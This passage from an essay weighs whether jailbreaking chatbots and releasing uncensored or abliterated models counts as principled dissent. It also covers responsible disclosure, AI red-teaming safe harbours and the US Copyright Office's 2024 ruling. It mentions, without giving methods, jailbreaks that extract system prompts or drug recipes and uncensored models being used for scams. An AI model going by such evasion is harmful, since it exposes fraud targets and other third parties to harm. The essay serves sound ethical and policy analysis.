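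The reply is weaker as a defence of removing refusals altogether. Even if it is unfair to restrict the honest majority because of a few offenders, exposing everyone to those offenders for the majority's convenience also needs a justification. Many of the people who receive scam messages have never used an uncensored model.

### Are private companies different?

Feinberg was writing about criminal law, which can put people in prison. A company that only withholds a service can do so for reasons that would not justify a law, just as a bookshop may decline to stock erotica without violating the harm principle.

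Mill's text limits how far companies can rely on this. He thought society could practise a "social tyranny" worse than many kinds of political oppression, because it leaves people fewer ways to escape. Blasi stresses that Mill was as concerned with private power over speakers as with government power. If a handful of companies all refused the same political topic, they could have an effect Mill feared, even if no government passed a law.

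Feinberg also thought the most clearly objectionable kind of paternalism was treating adults like children for reasons other than their own good. He imagined a factory whose managers, purely for profit, treat adult workers like schoolchildren and make them ask permission to go to the toilet. A company that kept adults away from lawful erotica only to protect its reputation might deserve the same complaint. Whether it does depends on how demeaning the rule is and how easily people can go elsewhere.

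*Digital Domination* (2025) defends republican liberty, which means freedom from unaccountable power. Its examples are advertising and social media algorithms, which can influence people who have little control over them. Applied to chatbots, this idea implies that users have a legitimate grievance if a company can change its rules at will, even if the current rules are sensible. That grievance would support an appeals process, published rules and outside scrutiny. A dark LLM seller offers users none of these, and a jailbreak doesn't make the company more accountable to people who never use one.

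The difference between companies and the state matters much less when a request is plainly criminal. Mill wrote that "a public authority, or even a private person" who sees someone evidently preparing a crime need not wait until it happens to intervene. A company that declines to write a fake payroll email does less than Mill allowed, because it only withholds help. It needs a better reason to refuse when the request could just as easily be innocent, and a still better one when the only person at risk is the adult who asked.

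## When is jailbreaking dissent from a company's policy?

A user has a fair complaint against the company if a refusal protects nobody else, but getting round the refusal doesn't by itself express that complaint. A novelist, a critic of OpenAI and a thief could all type the same jailbreak. Whether any of them is dissenting depends on what they want to change, whom they tell, and what they do if the company catches them. Philosophers have developed criteria like these for people who break the law in protest, and most of those criteria also work for people who break a company's rules.

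### Breaking a rule in order to argue

The most widely accepted account of civil disobedience comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his work, he defined it as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually aimed at changing a law or government policy.

Rawls used "public" to mean that people act openly and give fair notice, as if making a speech to the majority. He used "political" to mean that they appeal to principles of justice their fellow citizens share, and not only to their own morality or interests. They avoid violence partly because injuring people is a poor way to address them, and Rawls added that any interference with other people's civil liberties tends to obscure the protest. They also accept the legal consequences as evidence of their sincerity, because it is hard to convince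 strangers that one is breaking a rule on principle.

An act can fit this definition and still be unjustified. Rawls would normally reserve civil disobedience for clear and substantial injustices, such as denying a minority the vote, and would expect people to try ordinary appeals first. He thought most tax laws didn't qualify because their justice was too debatable. A chatbot's refusal to write a love scene matters less than voting rights or taxes. DeepSeek's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square is a better candidate for justified disobedience, because it suppresses political information.

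Rawls was writing about nearly just democracies, where citizens have a duty to obey laws that a majority has passed. OpenAI isn't elected, and a user who breaks its terms of service may be breaking only a contract. Disobeying a company therefore needs less justification than disobeying a democratic law. The protest is also less likely to work, because voters persuaded by it can't directly change the company's policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* notes that several scholars accept banks, health insurers and private universities as proper targets, so including AI companies is reasonable. Users who owe the company little still have the same duty to people a jailbreak might harm.

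### Covert and uncivil acts

Other philosophers think Rawls excluded too much. Kimberley Brownlee accepts that people may have to act in secret, provided they take responsibility afterwards. On this view, Edward Snowden's leak of US surveillance documents was civil disobedience, because he came forward and tried to justify what he had done after copying them covertly. Brownlee still expects the act to communicate something to an audience, and she sees an objector's attempt to avoid detection altogether as a reason to doubt their sincerity.

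Candice Delmas calls disobedience "civil" only if it is open. She uses "uncivil disobedience" for principled acts that are covert, evasive, violent or offensive, whether or not they are justified. Some of these acts convey a message only incidentally. People who break into a laboratory to rescue animals, for example, mainly want to end the animals' suffering. Delmas argues that people can have a duty to resist injustice, sometimes by uncivil means.

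Suppose someone anonymously posts a jailbreak with an explanation of why a rule is unjust, and never comes forward. Neither Rawls nor Brownlee would call this civil disobedience. Delmas could call it uncivil disobedience and judge it on its merits. All three would exclude a person who had no principled objection to the rule.

In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), the American political scientist James Scott described how poor villagers in a Malaysian rice-growing area, who rarely protested openly, dragged their feet, pilfered and feigned ignorance. He called this everyday resistance because the villagers meant to reduce what richer people could take from them. For Scott, resistance didn't have to be public, organised or selfless. A novelist who tells a chatbot that an explicit scene is for a medical textbook is doing something similar.

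Scott's villagers had good reason to hide their resistance, since they could lose their livelihoods if they openly defied their employers. Most people who resent a chatbot's refusals can criticise the company by name without any risk, so they have less excuse for secrecy. Some users do have reason to hide, such as researchers who fear losing an account they need for work, or people whose government punishes the questions they want to ask. Scott's idea, like Foucault's counter-conduct, describes how people resist, which does not show that they are right.

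In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Publishing a jailbreak to criticise a rule is voice, and running an altered model at home is exit. Exit solves the customer's problem, but the company learns little about what went wrong. Hirschman worried that the customers who care most about quality may leave first, so the company loses the complaints that might have led it to improve. But he also saw that a company may take complaints more seriously if its customers can leave.

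A published jailbreak can be both dissent from a company's policy and a way to evade it. The post may criticise a rule, while the working prompt lets every reader get round that rule without persuading anybody.

### Five cases

The table applies these criteria to five typical cases. Real people can fall between them.

| Case | Done openly? | Aims to change a rule? | Accepts the consequences? | Voice or exit? | Who might count it as resistance |
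|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who discloses a flaw | Yes | Often, but may want stricter refusals | Usually | Voice | Rawls, Brownlee, Delmas |
| Jailbreaker who posts results | Yes, often under a pseudonym | Sometimes | Partly | Both | Delmas; Brownlee if they identify themselves |
| Novelist who evades a filter in private | No | Seldom | No | Neither | Scott |
| Developer who publishes an uncensored model | Yes | Sometimes | Often breaks no rule | Mainly exit | Delmas, if it breaks a rule |
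| Seller of a dark LLM | Only to customers | No | No | Sells exit | None |

The researcher comes closest to Rawls's model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes an artist, Reid Southen, who tested the image generator Midjourney and reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Southen, who is also one of the paper's authors, published the findings under his own name. Rawls would call this protest indirect, because Southen was complaining about copying, not about the limits on testing.

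Researchers who report jailbreaks usually want the company to fix them. They may dissent from the company's claim that its product is safe, or from its ban on testing, but they are not objecting to the model's refusals, so their work lends little support to someone who wants those refusals removed. If the company invited the test, the researchers aren't disobeying the company either.

Pliny, the best-known public jailbreaker, meets some of the criteria. They publish openly, give interviews and explain their objection to companies' control over information. But they use a pseudonym, so they do not meet Brownlee's requirement that people identify themselves. A company can close their account but cannot hold the person behind it responsible. Pliny also enjoys jailbreaking as a game, but this matters less, since some scholars count even the deliberately playful attacks by the hacker group Anonymous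 as civil disobedience.

What Pliny publishes matters more. The extracted system prompts support criticism of the companies. A methamphetamine recipe proves that the guardrails failed, but it doesn't prove that they should be weaker.

A novelist who rewords a request to get past a refusal isn't addressing anyone. Rawls used the term "conscientious evasion" for covertly breaking a rule on conscientious grounds, such as secretly breaking a law on returning escaped slaves. Most novelists who reword a request don't fit this category, because they just want to finish a chapter. Delmas argues that when many people evade a rule, the combined effect can come close to protest. Her argument is slightly more plausible for a hosted chatbot than for most covert acts, because the company can read the logs and see which refusals people work hardest to avoid.

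But the novelist doesn't need to justify the jailbreak as dissent. If the scene is lawful and stays private, the only thing to excuse is a minor breach of contract. Calling that breach resistance exaggerates its importance and doesn't make it more acceptable.

Hartford is more open than Pliny because he published his models and arguments under his own name. But many open-weight models have licences that allow people to alter them, and a developer who does what the licence permits is not disobeying anyone. Hartford's essay is a form of voice and his models give other people an exit, but most people who download a Dolphin model have probably never read the essay.

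The seller of a dark LLM meets none of the criteria that matter. Charging money doesn't rule out sincerity, but someone who resells jailbroken access to a mainstream model depends on the rule they break. If xAI dropped all its restrictions on Grok, a dissenter would be pleased, but Kriminal would go out of business because nobody would need to pay it for an unrestricted version.

### When criminals use a protest release

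A developer might release an uncensored model in protest at companies' control over AI, and a fraudster might then use it to write scam messages. Weidmann's situation is similar. He defends Heretic on political grounds, and Michigan Public reported that a cybercrime forum user recommended it for scam calls.

A sincere protest can wrong people who have no part in the dispute, even if it is nonviolent and breaks no law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawful strike by ambulance workers, which may do more harm than minor vandalism. A peaceful and legal software release can likewise need a strong justification.

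The developer's first duty is to anticipate misuse. Nobody can predict every use of a model, but fraud is an obvious use of one that refuses nothing, especially now that users of criminal forums recommend such tools to each other. Before releasing the model, the developer should consider how much harm people would do with it that they couldn't do otherwise, which the break-even calculation also requires.

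The developer should also ask whether a more selective release would make the same point. Someone protesting against the ban on adult fiction could train a model to write explicit scenes but still refuse to write phishing emails. This would take more work than abliteration and might not be reliable. A determined offender could also remove the remaining refusals. But the protest would be just as strong, because the ability to write phishing emails doesn't support an argument about fiction.

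Weidmann would probably reject this compromise. He objects to powerful people having unrestricted models while others do not, and a selective release would preserve that inequality. His position is consistent but harder to defend, because his protest succeeds only if strangers can get the unrestricted tool, including those who will use it against people who never agreed to the risk. Even if he is sincere, he still has to show that preventing a concentration of power is worth that harm.

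Someone who publishes a jailbreak can more easily choose what to release. They can show what the model produced without revealing the prompt, or give the prompt to the company first and publish it later. Security researchers usually keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days, which gives the company time to fix it while the deadline prevents it from suppressing the report.

Holding back details also has drawbacks. Readers can't check a result without the prompt, and Longpre and colleagues report that uncertainty about what to publish leads some researchers to share findings only with close contacts. The work is then harder to reproduce, and the public may learn of a danger late. Delaying publication also helps less when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, and it doesn't let the developer fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

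Withdrawal is the weakest safeguard. A company can often block a published jailbreak, but a developer who deletes an uncensored model can't delete other people's copies. Someone who learns that criminals are using a release should at least stop distributing and improving it while they reconsider. Weidmann instead plans to keep Heretic available despite any takedowns, which Rawls would see as closer to militant resistance than to civil disobedience. Because withdrawing a model achieves so little, a developer needs to take much more care before releasing one than someone does before posting a prompt.

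### Reporting flaws and getting access

A protest that exposes strangers to harm is harder to justify if the protester had a safer way to object. Researchers have several such ways, though all are limited.

Longpre and colleagues compared seven AI companies in early 2024 and found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta offered bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. Some also had a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. But these promises mostly covered ordinary security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and excluded jailbreaks and hateful output. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

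The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers can't judge how often this happened or whether each suspension was unfair. In 2023, leading AI companies had promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that few had kept that promise.

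Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily commit to two safe harbours. In the legal safe harbour, companies would not sue researchers who followed agreed rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and protecting other people's data. In the technical safe harbour, companies would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would reinstate any suspended by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or an independent body could hear appeals. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour.

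The proposal would not legalise misuse, because anyone who claimed protection would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. It also would not protect researchers from criminal law, which matters for image models because producing some images is a crime even during a test.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other businesses, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if a third party does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Adoption is voluntary, so the safe harbour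 helps only researchers testing the systems of companies that have adopted it.

Some companies instead choose who may test their models. OpenAI runs a network of outside testers who apply to join, and it decides which of them to use for each job. Some may work as little as five to ten hours a year. This is a sensible way to find flaws before criminals do, and vetting gives the company some assurance about whom it is helping. But it is a poor channel for dissent because OpenAI commissions the tests. Anthropic accepts reports from outsiders and says it supports their right to publish, but under its terms they may not disclose a flaw to anyone else without notice from the company.

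Vetted access also favours people with connections. Longpre and colleagues say researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped them get into its programmes, while others heard nothing back. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers outside the elite feared losing their accounts and their chances of a job at these companies. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did research despite the obstacles, so it leaves out those who gave up and could understate the problem.

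### The Copyright Office's decision

Researchers also sought protection from the US government. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bars people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office recommends exemptions every three years, and in 2023 researchers petitioned for one that would let them test generative AI for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. The government's telecommunications agency supported an exemption, citing academics who said the law had discouraged their work. Opponents called the proposal too broad and premature.

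In October 2024, the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption from section 1201 for AI security research, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The Office reasoned that an exemption wouldn't help because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official who said the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

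Although the Copyright Office refused the request, it stated that using jailbreak prompts does not in itself violate section 1201, and neither does opening a new account after a ban, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The article presents the decision as a success for the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for that clarification, but warns that it is not a safe harbour and that researchers could still face claims under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under that act, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

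In the same round, the government renewed exemptions for people who jailbreak phones, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers, and no one opposed the renewals. These exemptions let owners change what their devices can run. Hartford makes a similar argument about his own computer, but neither the exemptions nor his argument extends to hosted chatbots.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the first comments on ten groups of proposed exemptions. Even if an AI proposal succeeds, companies could still close researchers' accounts, which the Office identified as the main difficulty in 2024.

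### Contesting the rules themselves

None of these channels is meant for the novelist. Bug bounties pay people for reporting guardrail failures, but the novelist objects to guardrails that worked. HackerOne and the Department of Justice define good-faith research as access solely to test for or correct flaws, so someone who wants to finish a love scene doesn't qualify.

Users who disagree with a company's policy can publish criticism, move to another company, or take part when a company consults the public about its rules. OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec reaches beyond specialists and exposes nobody to harm, but the company makes the final decision, and people who never hear of the consultation have no say. People targeted by fraudsters also have no say, and many of them have never used a chatbot but have an interest in keeping some refusals.

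OpenAI shelved its plan to allow erotica, so its critics can fairly say that they tried ordinary appeals without success, which comes close to meeting Rawls's condition. This strengthens the case for bypassing the model's refusal to write adult fiction. It doesn't justify publishing a tool that removes all its other refusals, because the people who asked for adult fiction were not asking for help with fraud.
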